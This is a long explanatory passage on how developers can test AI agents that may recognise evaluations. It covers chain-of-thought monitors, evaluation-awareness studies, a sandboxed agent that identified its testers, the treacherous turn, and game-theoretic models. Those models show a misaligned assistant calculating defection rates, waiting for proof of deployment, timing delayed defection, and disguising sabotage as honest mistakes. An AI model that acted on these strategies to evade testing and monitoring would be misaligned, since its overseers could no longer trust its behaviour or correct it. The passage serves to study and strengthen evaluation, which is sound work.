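OpenAI compares monitors that see only a model's chain of thought, only its actions, or both. Its tests suggest that actions alone would reveal many kinds of highly destructive behaviour. Actions are much less useful for detecting subtler kinds, such as deliberately doing poor work on safety research, which can look the same as an honest mistake. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

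This affects the earlier comparison between Astra and Sol, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitor judged misalignment from the chain of thought, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour, and part of the apparent improvement might not be real. This is less likely for serious actions such as deleting stored data, which are visible in the commands. It is a greater concern for the less serious flags, which fell in categories including deception and concealed uncertainty.

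The coding agent's company will face the same problem if its new agent writes shorter or vaguer reasoning than the old one. The company could grade both agents' runs again with the chain of thought removed. If the new agent still looked better, less revealing reasoning couldn't explain that difference. But this comparison would cover only misbehaviour the grader can recognise from actions and messages alone.

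## Whether the copy can recognise the test, and what it does then

The last of the four premises is that the copy does not behave differently because it is in a test. This premise fails only if the copy recognises the test and changes its behaviour as a result. Recognition alone does not show that behaviour has changed, though writers on the subject often treat it as if it did. A coding agent could work out that its repository is a replica and go on deleting tests at the same rate, and the company's forecast would still be sound. Current models recognise ordinary tests very well, but it is much less clear how far this changes their behaviour.

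### Three measures of recognition

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. For *detection*, they tested what the model can recognise when asked, by giving finished transcripts to a fresh instance and asking whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. For *stated awareness*, a monitor searched the chain of thought for passages where the model reasoned that someone was testing its alignment. The broadest measure is *metagaming*, reasoning about how somebody might grade or supervise the work, whether or not the model concludes that it is in a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a model that considers whether hidden tests will catch the trick it used on a coding task.

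| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| The detector judges the transcript to be an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model reasons about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 62–76% |

The detector did equally well on tests of ability, such as SWE-bench. Most tests seem to have been identifiable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". The detector's false alarms in real traffic came mostly from people who were testing the model themselves or wanted help with schoolwork.

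Replayed conversations looked much more like real use. The detector called about 5% of them evaluations, and all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. A model can learn something from such a verdict only if the verdict is more common in tests than in deployment:

odds of a test after the verdict = odds before × P(verdict | test) / P(verdict | deployment)

The fraction is about 18 for traditional tests, so a model that started with odds of one to ten would end with odds of almost two to one. It is close to 1 for replayed conversations, so the verdict would barely change the model's odds.

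This result covers ChatGPT conversations in which the model wrote one new response. An agent on a long task may make hundreds of tool calls, and every simulated reply is another chance for a mistake. If each reply had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the simulation, a run with 500 calls would reveal it about 39% of the time. The best evidence for agents is the earlier comparison of Codex runs, in which a judge picked the simulated ending as the real one 49.5% of the time. But it covered only the last turn of each session, and the judge could only read what had happened, while an agent that suspects a simulation can investigate its surroundings.

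The question given to the detector also affects which signs it checks for. When asked to spot an evaluation, GPT-5.2 checked for exam questions. A model with information about replay might check for other signs, such as a date in a file that is later than the conversation.

### Awareness that the model does not state

The easiest measure of awareness to collect is how often a model states that it is being tested, and this has been rising. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge one frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

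A low rate of stated awareness is harder to interpret. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* also reports that Anthropic's Mythos model acted as though it knew it was being tested, with no trace of this in its chain of thought. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, found very few statements of awareness but warns that models probably notice tests without saying so. The study also had access to only part of the reasoning of most of the models.

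Heidari and colleagues looked for unstated awareness of being tested inside six openly available models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. They then used this difference to sort real chats from benchmark questions. At each model's best layer, a benchmark question ranked as more test-like than a real chat over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at most 6.1% of any model's answers contained even a weak sign of awareness, and prompts with a stronger internal signal were hardly more likely to produce one, with a correlation below 0.19 across all models and layers.

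The internal signal may not show that the model believes it is being tested. Benchmark questions differ from chats in tone, length and subject, and a measurement that separates the two could be detecting any of these differences.

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by building a model whose beliefs show in its actions. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* used models that had learned to add type hints, short notes about the kind of data a program handles, whenever they believed they were in an evaluation. If a model added extra hints without mentioning a test, that would reveal awareness it had not stated. The models stated nearly all of their awareness when they could reason before answering, but left a significant amount unstated when instructed to answer at once. This is mildly reassuring about models that write out their reasoning, though these models had an artificial habit and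 no reason to hide it.

A tester can also make the copy say less often that it is being tested without making the test more convincing. Igor Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, reports that the measures in Petri, Anthropic's auditing program, are good at reducing such statements, but that models can still identify the test transcripts when asked directly. He says he has built other tests that models could not distinguish from real traffic. The coding agent's company should therefore search the chain of thought for such statements and also ask a fresh copy to classify the transcripts as test or real.

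### What an agent found out from inside a sandbox

In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their own research platform and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. They blocked its network access, except for the internal connection to its language model.

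OpenClaw identified AISI by name, the cloud provider and the hardware, and worked out the full name of the employee running the experiment. It also reconstructed how the institute routes requests to its models. It found the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had trained, which it used to put together an accurate history of the institute's research. It concluded from what it knew of AISI's work that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. After each round the researchers removed the clues they knew about, but OpenClaw repeatedly recovered the same information in another way.

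The agent had instructions to investigate, so the experiment shows what it could discover but doesn't measure how often an agent would investigate during ordinary work. The result is still serious for anyone who relies on hiding the test, because AISI's staff tried several times to hide it and failed.

Removing everything that might identify the tester can leave the environment too tidy. A working repository has abandoned branches, old error logs and files that nobody remembers creating, and AISI warns that an environment without such things can itself signal a test. The company in the example has an easier task than AISI, because the agent would expect to find the company's name. It needs to remove only the traces of the testing team.

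*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined several openly available models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and found that their awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario looked. Deleting lines in the system prompt that told the model to reflect on its own thinking removed this awareness, even in capable models.

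A copy's suspicion does not always make the test less valid. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that if a task itself makes a model suspicious, and the same task occurs equally often in deployment, the model will be suspicious there too. For example, a bug report that reads like an exam question is still a fair test if the company's engineers write that way. Reviewers at OpenAI confirmed metagaming in real use, in about 0.01% of a sample of the company's internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses.

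### The argument from cost

*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* describes how an AI system could recognise deployment without finding any flaw in a simulation. The system estimates how much its surroundings would have cost to fake and whether any tester would have paid that much. The essay assumes that the system is capable, misaligned, able to plan, and broadly informed about how developers test and use AI. Such a system does its work well by default, and acts on its own aims only when it judges that a fake would have been too expensive.

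Many tempting situations are easy to fake. Anyone can type a message in which they claim to control a country's nuclear weapons and offer to make the AI ruler of the world, but the system would assume it was being tested and decline. It is harder to fake a situation in which the system is spying on a foreign government's computers, with open access to the internet and a free choice of what to read. The tester would have to invent every document the system might open and make the documents consistent with one another and with the news. The system would need to find only one relevant error to recognise the test.

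A rough calculation shows how this works. If testers have a budget *B* and each fake costs *c*, they can stage at most *B*/*c* of them. If the same kind of situation really occurs *M* times, the share of such situations that are tests is at most

(*B*/*c*) / (*B*/*c* + *M*)

Suppose testers have a budget of a million dollars. If each staged coding request costs one dollar, they could stage a million, far more than the 52,000 real ones the company's agent receives in a year. If a convincing imitation of an entire company costs $500,000, they could stage only two. A system that also met 1,000 real situations of this second kind could be 99.8% sure that any given one was real.

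The essay separates evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test as a test, from deployment awareness, which is recognising real use as real. Testers usually work on evaluation awareness. But if a model never has internet access in dangerous tests and always has it in real use, it can infer from the connection alone that the situation is real, however realistic the tests are. To prevent this, the developer would have to restrict the model's information equally in both settings, which, according to the essay, would make the model useless for the most valuable tasks. Adding deliberate errors to the model's information in real use wouldn't help much either, because nobody can safely corrupt the facts that the job depends on.

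The best reply is that the effort required depends on who runs the test. An outsider would have to invent the company's files and conversations, but the company already has them. Replay uses real records, which agree with one another because they describe events that happened. The near-equal detection rates for real and replayed ChatGPT traffic, and the near-even result for Codex, suggest that a developer can, with little effort, make tests that today's models can't easily tell from ordinary use. The essay itself describes testing on real work as the most promising countermeasure.

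Testers using replay still have to keep the copy from seeing later events. In the essay's example, a researcher uses a real grant proposal to test whether a model would sabotage it. The test takes place after the deadline, so the model may come across the email confirming that the proposal was submitted. The same could happen in the coding agent's test. The developer's message says a release is due at four, but if the copy can read the live bug tracker, it may see that someone closed the bug three months ago. The company would need to give the copy the tracker as it stood on the day of the message.

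Replay also can't present the copy with an opportunity that no earlier agent had, such as taking over the company's servers unnoticed. The near-parity results are therefore good evidence about common faults such as deleting tests, but weak evidence about the rare opportunities for serious harm that the cost argument is about.

The strategy also constrains the system that follows it, which has to behave well in every real situation that would have been easy to fake. Most requests to a coding agent are of this kind, so a company that kept its agent to such work would be fairly safe even if the agent were hostile. However, companies will have a commercial reason to give a reliable agent more access. The essay also acknowledges that nobody has a formal account of how the difficulty of faking a task grows with its importance, so its central claim remains a conjecture.

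It suggests that a developer could immediately try asking the model for help. The developer would explain why tests are necessary, and tell the model not to examine its surroundings more than the task requires and to report if it becomes sure whether it is in a simulation or the real world. Ignoring these instructions would be some evidence of misalignment, although some tasks would reveal the setting even to a cooperative model.

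### Whether a system would know that it had left the simulation

*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, responds to a proposal to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it can never be sure that it has reached the real world. The hope is that if the AI later saw a chance to seize power, it might hold back in case its makers were still watching.

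They think a superhuman system would recognise the simulation. The real world is large enough to contain an explanation of how the system came to exist, including people who could have built it, and far more computing power than the system needs to run. A simulation usually contains neither. The real world also responds in ways that are hard to fake. If the system made a brilliant trade on the stock market, a billion trades by intelligent people might follow within a day, and its keepers couldn't convincingly invent those trades. The system might wonder whether our whole universe is a simulation, but it would have no particular reason to think that whoever runs that simulation cares what happens to humans.

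This argument is persuasive for a superhuman system with free access to the world. But a copy that spends an hour working on a login page sees a few hundred files and cannot examine the stock market, so the simulation has to supply only what the original would have seen in that hour. Developers could also train a system in a simulated world that contains no information about ours, though such a system would be of little use to the company. A better imitation of one hour still doesn't answer the argument about deployment, because the original will have many more hours to notice that its surroundings are real.

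### The treacherous turn

Recognising the test matters most if the system has a reason to exploit that knowledge. Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument about this is known as the *treacherous turn*. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes the central passage, which can be broken down into five premises and a conclusion.

1. The keepers will release the system only if it behaves well in a controlled environment.
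2. The system has aims that the keepers would not accept, and it could achieve them better after release.
3. It understands both of these facts.
4. It is able to behave well for as long as the test lasts, and willing to wait.
5. It can tell when its keepers are no longer able to stop it.

A system with bad aims that recognises the test will behave well during it and pursue those aims later. A system with good aims will also behave well, so the testers cannot tell from good behaviour which kind they have.

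If a friendly system always passes and a hostile one passes with probability *h*, then

odds of friendly to hostile after a pass = odds before × 1/*h*

When all five premises hold, *h*, the probability that a hostile system passes the test, is close to 1, so a pass barely changes the odds that the system is friendly. If a hostile system would fail half the time, a pass doubles those odds.

The premise about the keepers' decision describes what testing is for. The premise about hostile aims is the most disputed, and Bostrom doesn't try to establish it, only to show what a test would reveal if a system had such aims. The argument also requires a system willing to wait, which rules out many systems, because one that cares only about finishing its present task gains nothing by holding back until next year. And a system may misjudge when its keepers have become powerless. In a staged release,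 a hostile agent that acts too early on one unimportant repository reveals itself while the company can still undo the damage. Bostrom restricts his claim to sufficiently intelligent systems, which presumably make few such mistakes.

A system could also behave differently after release without having planned to. Holden Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, after the king who divided his kingdom between two daughters because they flattered him. People who behave well under someone's authority may behave differently once they have power over that person, and may not know beforehand that they will. Testers can't observe how a system acts when it really has power over them, because they still control it during the test.

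### Passing a test without strategy or intent

A system can behave better in a test without having any aims. In 2015, American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The software checked for signs such as a steering wheel that nobody was turning, and it ran the pollution controls fully only when it found them. Volkswagen intended to deceive the regulators, but the software only followed a rule. Testing an identical copy of the car in the usual laboratory would have produced the same clean result.

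Muehlhauser reprints an account of another case, in which nobody intended any deception. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations and compete for room. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to prevent such improvements to study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

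Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some mutants stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test, returned to the population and replicated quickly there. He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, and one that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication in the normal environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

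Ofria's test removed the fast-replicating organisms it could detect, and over many generations the ones it couldn't detect took over. Muehlhauser presents this as a treacherous turn that has already happened. It matches the outward pattern of one, but the organisms had no aims and understood nothing.

### Correcting a system against one simulation

A developer who repeatedly corrects an AI system can select for passing the test in the same way. Suppose the coding agent's company finds that its agent deletes tests, and trains 1,000 altered versions of it. In the simulation, 900 still delete tests. Of the other 100, 80 have stopped everywhere, and 20 have stopped only when the tool replies have the slightly tidy wording of the tool simulator. Once the company discards the 900 failures, 20% of the remaining versions behave well only in the simulation, up from 2%. Further rounds in the same simulation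 can't separate these from the 80 that stopped everywhere.

The 3,000 new requests the company drew after changing its instructions protect against a correction that works only for the old requests. They wouldn't protect against this fault, because the same simulator answers them. The company would need a second simulation, built differently and never used for corrections, or a check on real sessions.

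Karnofsky writes that if developers train a model to deceive less and then observe less deception, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving or at judging when it would get caught. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed cleaner than most during a crackdown on doping but was hiding his drug use with unusual skill.

There is evidence that ordinary *reinforcement learning* makes models think more about tests. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. OpenAI found that stated awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage of o3's training, before any safety training and with no alignment tests among the tasks. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites a study by the AI company Goodfire and AISI in which stated awareness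 nearly doubled between two versions of an open model, OLMo, that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, also found a large rise in OLMo after reinforcement learning and little difference between the two stages before it. OpenAI's explanation is that thinking about how a grader works helps a model earn a high score on almost any task.

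Later safety training can leave developers with Karnofsky's uncertainty. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 had to record measurements that exceeded a limit and was under strong pressure to falsify them. Between the end of reinforcement learning and release, falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing about the grader.

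OpenAI adds that the problem may continue after release. If developers turn every failure they catch in deployment into a new test and train until the model passes, the failures they miss remain uncorrected. Over time this could favour a model that misbehaves where nobody is watching.

### Experiments on belief and conduct

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested and keep everything else the same, because observation alone is unreliable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw GPT-5 reason about being in a test and change its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. But when OpenAI examined a test in which o3 could lie to a safety board, it found that over the course of reinforcement learning the model reasoned more and more about oversight, while its rate of misbehaviour ended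 close to where it began.

The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how models' values bias their answers without the models acknowledging it. In one experiment, it added a sentence before each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The models expressed more awareness of being tested, and their answers were much less biased. A tester whose model recognised the test would therefore have underestimated the bias. The added sentence may also have worked as an instruction to be careful, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model believing it is being tested.

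Changing only what a model writes about tests seems to affect its behaviour less. Jonnalagadda (2026), in a draft report, cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted or removed sentences about evaluation partway through the reasoning of openly available models. This had a limited effect on the models' behaviour. But a model may still believe it is being tested after someone deletes the sentence saying so, so the belief itself could still have a large effect.

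Larger effects have come from *steering*, in which researchers add or remove a pattern in the model's internal activity while it runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing a pattern linked to fake or suspicious content made the model much less likely to say it was being tested, and misaligned behaviour increased. Anthropic repeated this with a later model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The steered model behaved worse than Claude Opus 4.5 did without steering, but better than Sonnet 4.5. Other awareness patterns, and random ones used for comparison, had much smaller effects.

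These results suggest that the unsteered tests made both models look somewhat better than they were. But the pattern that researchers suppress may also help the model refuse harmful requests. If so, suppressing it will increase misbehaviour whether or not the model recognises the test.

Feng and colleagues tested this possibility in an open model, QwQ-32B. They found the 5,000 *neurons*, individual units in the model's network, whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning. Holding these neurons at their usual level for the other sentences almost eliminated statements of awareness of being tested. Across the models and benchmarks they tried, the rate of such statements fell from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

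QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the change, even in runs that would not have mentioned a test anyway. The loss of statements about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. The researchers then repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that directly supports refusal. Statements of awareness stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals came back. So roughly half of the apparent effect of awareness on conduct arose because the neurons involved in these statements also directly support refusal. The rest could include an effect of unstated awareness, since the intervention also weakened an internal signal of it, but the experiment doesn't prove this. Anthropic's results may involve a similar overlap, although nobody has done the same analysis on its models.

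Steering works better when researchers know what the model has learned. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Hua and others on a model deliberately trained to behave differently in evaluations. Steering made the model act as it would in deployment, even though the prompt still contained a clue that it was being tested.

The kind of test a model believes it is in also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues against trying to suppress awareness as a single quantity. Sometimes a model reasons that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user is testing its boundaries. The paper reports that the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was one of ability. Recognising a test could therefore make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request.

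OpenAI saw something similar when it told o3 that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its release. Between reinforcement learning and release, the share of runs in which the model thought about the evaluation, known as metagaming, rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. The share in which it misbehaved, for instance by answering badly on purpose, also rose, from 1.7% to 10.8%.

A model may misbehave because it believes the testers want to see misbehaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers this as an alternative to the idea that test-sensitive models are scheming. Steering a small open model with patterns linked to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with patterns linked to scheming. Models trained to be more sycophantic also seemed better at noticing signs of a test. These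 results show that a wish to please could produce the same sensitivity, but not which explanation is right for any particular model. If an agent deletes a test in the simulation because the scenario seems to invite it, the company may reject an agent that would have worked honestly in the real world.

The company could measure the effect on its own agent by running the 3,000 requests again with a sentence saying that the session is a test, and comparing the number of deletions. If there were six deletions without the sentence and none with it, chance alone would produce that split about once in 64 times. Six and two would be much less convincing, and the company would need more runs or requests that tempt the agent more often. A sentence saying that the session is live would be harder to interpret, because engineers don't normally write that and the agent might take it as a sign of a test.

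## What testing shows when the copy may act strategically

Bostrom's argument implies that *h*, the probability that a hostile system passes the test, is close to 1, but only if the system can tell when its keepers have lost the power to stop it. A system that can't tell a test from deployment risks exposing itself in a simulation if it misbehaves and missing a real opportunity if it behaves well. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to calculate *h* for such a system from its aims and the testers' rules.

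*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies game theory to any system that behaves as if it were reasoning strategically. Such a system doesn't have to scheme consciously, just as Volkswagen's software and Ofria's digital organisms didn't.

### The evaluation game

In the simplest model, an evaluator gives a task to one copy of an AI system and sees whether it *complies*, doing what the evaluator wants, or *defects*. If the evaluator then decides to deploy the system, a second copy faces the same kind of task in the real world. A misaligned system receives a payoff of 1 if the second copy defects, and 0 if the evaluator never deploys the system.

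In game theory, an *information set* is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart, so the player has to follow the same rule in all of them. For the evaluator, an aligned system that complies and a misaligned one that complies are in the same information set. If the test is convincing, the AI can't tell it from deployment, so the tested copy and the deployed copy follow the same rule and can act differently only by chance.

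In most games, players remember their own earlier moves. But a deployed copy that remembered the test would know that the test was over, so the evaluation game needs *imperfect recall*. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a player with imperfect recall as one that can't always work out from its present information set what it has already seen and done. If the player can reach the same information set more than once in a single play of the game, it is also *absentminded*. People are rarely absentminded in this strict sense, but testers can make software absentminded by starting every run from the same saved state.

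Suppose a misaligned AI faces a single test, defects with probability *p* in both the test and deployment, and gains nothing from complying. It passes the test with probability 1 − *p* and then defects with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. The evaluator then catches the AI half the time, and an AI that passes still complies half the time in deployment. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call the first effect *screening* and the second *disciplining*.

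A copy given a task might reconsider this plan. Under the plan, half of all tests end in failure, so there are two tests for every deployment, and the copy could reasonably assign a probability of two thirds to being in a test. Defecting now benefits the copy only if it is deployed, which has a probability of one third. Complying benefits it only if this is a test and the next copy defects, which also has a probability of one third (two thirds times one half). Because these probabilities are equal, the copy has no reason to change the plan.

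Philosophers disagree about this way of counting. Another rule splits the probability first between the possible histories (failing or passing the test) and then between the moments in each history. It puts the probability of being in a test at three quarters. If the copy then weighs its two options as before, complying looks better, so the copy abandons its plan. Chen and colleagues assume that a capable system would reason in one of the ways that avoid this inconsistency.

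### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

Kovařík and colleagues extend the game to a coding assistant, where defecting means writing code with a security hole. The company runs the assistant on *N* = 1,000 tests and, if none reveals a defection, uses it 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks the assistant is as likely to be misaligned as aligned, and an aligned assistant never defects.

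A naive argument for safety assumes that a misaligned assistant, like a faulty machine, defects at a fixed rate whether or not anyone is watching. If that rate is 1%, the assistant would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The odds that an assistant that has passed is misaligned would then be below 1 in 20,000.

A strategic assistant chooses how often it defects. If it always knows whether it is in a test, it complies in all 1,000 tests and then defects in all 10,000 real tasks, so the company learns nothing about its aims from a pass. The tests would still show that the assistant can write secure code, which helps if the company is worried only about incompetence.

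If the assistant can never tell, it has to choose one defection rate *p* for tests and deployment alike. Suppose that each defection in deployment is worth 1 to it, and each time it complies in deployment is worth *u*, a number below 1. Its expected payoff per planned use is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*]

The first factor is the probability of passing every test, and the second is the average payoff from a use. Writing *q* for 1 − *p* turns this into *q*ᴺ − (1 − *u*)*q*ᴺ⁺¹. Setting the derivative to zero gives *q* = *N* / [(*N* + 1)(1 − *u*)], so the best defection rate is

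*p* = 1 − *N* / [(*N* + 1)(1 − *u*)]

If *u* is 0, the assistant doesn't care whether it complies in deployment or stays unused. Its best rate is then 1 in 1,001. At that rate, it has about a 37% chance of escaping detection, and if it does, it writes about ten security holes in 10,000 uses.

A larger *u* makes the assistant more careful, and *p* falls to zero when *u* reaches 1/(*N* + 1). Suppose an assistant that never defects started to do so at a tiny rate *ε*. It would gain *ε*(1 − *u*) per use, but its chance of failing a test would rise by about *Nε*, and failing would lose it *u* per use. The change is worthwhile only if 1 − *u* is greater than *Nu*, which means *u* must be below 1/(*N* + 1). With 1,000 tests, an assistant that values complying a thousandth as much as defecting never defects.

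A negative *u* means the assistant would rather stay unused than comply. It then defects more often, and the tests almost always catch it. The table below compares these cases.

| The misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Defections in 10,000 uses after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 1 in 23,000 | 100 |
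| Always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Never recognises tests, *u* = −0.01 | 0.002% | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| Never recognises tests, *u* = 0 | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Never recognises tests, *u* = 0.001 | 100% | 50% | 0 |

The last three rows differ only in how the assistant feels about complying, and that difference is barely a hundredth of the value of a defection. No company could measure *u* that precisely. A clean result could therefore mean that the assistant is almost certainly aligned, or it could show only that the tests are deterring it from defecting, and provide no evidence about its aims. Either is acceptable to the company, but in the second case the good behaviour lasts only as long as the assistant is unsure whether it is being tested.

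### Waiting for a sign of deployment

An assistant that usually can't tell where it is may occasionally find proof. Chen and colleagues model this with tasks that contain either conclusive evidence of the setting or no evidence at all, and Kovařík and colleagues apply the model to the coding assistant. Let *t* be the share of tests that give themselves away, and *d* the share of real tasks that prove to be real. A misaligned assistant complies when it knows that it is in a test and defects when it knows that it is deployed. When it has no evidence, its best probability of complying is

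*c* = *N* / [(*N* + 1)(1 − *u*)(1 − *d*)] − *t* / [(*N* + 1)(1 − *t*)]

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the result lies outside that range.

Suppose the tests are flawless (*t* = 0) and *u* is also 0. The assistant then complies in every test once *d* reaches 1/(*N* + 1), or about one real task in a thousand. If the assistant can tell that one real task in a hundred is real, it passes every test and then defects about 100 times in 10,000 uses. Another 100,000 tests wouldn't help, because the assistant has no reason to defect in any of them.

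Adding tests can even make detection less likely. If one real task in 2,000 contains proof that it is real, 1,000 tests have about a 39% chance of catching the assistant. With 2,000 tests, defecting without proof is no longer worth the risk, so the assistant waits for proof and the chance of catching it drops to zero. The extra tests still reduce the damage after release, from about ten defections to about five, but the company would be mistaken to treat the longer run of clean results as stronger evidence of good intent.

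Kovařík and colleagues mention a product with a similar delay. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, then began rejecting them several months after a software update. The delay was meant to make detection less likely. The printers didn't need a way to detect tests, because no test was likely to last that long. A coding agent could time a change in its behaviour the same way by checking the date of its oldest note.

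The opposite problem arises when most tests are unconvincing and nothing in deployment proves that it is real. An assistant that sees no sign of a test can then infer that it is probably deployed. If 990 of the 1,000 tests are recognizable as tests and *u* is 0, the assistant defects on about 10% of tasks that contain no evidence. It has a 37% chance of passing, after which it defects about 1,000 times in 10,000 uses. The 1,000 tests restrain it roughly as much as ten convincing ones would. In this case, making the tests more convincing or running more of them does help.

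Chen and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If every sign that the AI might see in deployment also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability, a long enough series of tests will almost certainly catch a misaligned AI, however informative the signs are. This holds for an AI that would rather stay unused than comply. The company in the example could therefore add events to some simulated sessions that would otherwise occur only in real use, such as a customer's complaint about the agent's last change. A complaint would then give the agent some evidence that it had been deployed, but not proof.

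### Defections that look like compliance

In these calculations the evaluator recognises every defection. Kovařík and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a third action, *pretend*, which serves a misaligned AI's aims as well as possible without any risk of detection. A coding agent might choose a weak but defensible design, or leave a flaw that reviewers would take for an honest mistake. Pretending is worth more to the AI than complying and less than defecting openly. Since the evaluator can't distinguish pretending from compliance, a misaligned AI always pretends or defects rather than complying.

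The earlier formula still applies if *u* stands for the payoff from pretending. With 1,000 tests, if a hidden flaw is worth at least a thousandth of an open one, the AI never defects openly, passes every test and pretends in all 10,000 uses. More tests would only strengthen its preference for misbehaviour that the company can't see.

Most graders catch some misbehaviour of a given kind and miss the rest. If they catch a share *s* of defections, *u* is 0 and the AI knows *s*, it maximises (1 − *sp*)ᴺ × *p* by defecting at a rate of *p* = 1/[*s*(*N* + 1)]. If graders miss half of all defections, the AI therefore defects about 20 times in 10,000 uses, twice as often as it would if they caught every defection, with the same 37% chance of passing.

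Aligned systems can also make mistakes that graders catch, a possibility the models so far leave out. A company that rejects any agent for a single security hole might reject every agent it is offered, so it may prefer a rule that tolerates some failures.

### Holding the company to its rule

Chen and colleagues studied which rule is best. In their model, the company gains *G* if the deployed AI does the right thing and loses 1 if it does the wrong thing. A misaligned AI gains *R* from doing the wrong thing and loses 1 from doing the right thing, so it would rather not be deployed than do the right thing. Suppose *G* is 1, *R* is 9 and half of AIs are misaligned. On average, a company that deploys without testing would break even, while one that could read the AI's aims and deploy only aligned AIs would earn 0.5.

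The company can do better than that by deploying misaligned AIs too. A misaligned AI prefers deployment to staying unused as long as it has to comply less than *R*/(*R* + 1), or 90%, of the time. The company announces that it will deploy any AI that complies in at least 89% of a very large number of tests. A misaligned AI then complies slightly more often than that, almost certainly passes, and complies at the same rate in deployment. As the threshold approaches 90%, the company's earnings from a misaligned AI approach 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its average over both kinds of AI approaches 0.9.

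This works only if the company must do what it announced. Once it knows that even a misaligned AI would comply 89% of the time, it would gain by deploying an AI that had failed the test. An AI that expects to be deployed anyway has no reason to behave. Without a binding rule, the company can earn at most 0.5, the same as if it had read the AI's aims.

Testers can also keep an AI uncertain without erasing its memory, by drawing the number of tests at random. The AI remembers how many tasks it has done but doesn't know whether the next one is real. Chen and colleagues compare the two approaches. For the numbers in this example, the company's best average earnings with many tests are:

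| | Company bound by its rule | Company free to change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't remember earlier runs | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| AI remembers earlier runs | 0.9 | 0 |

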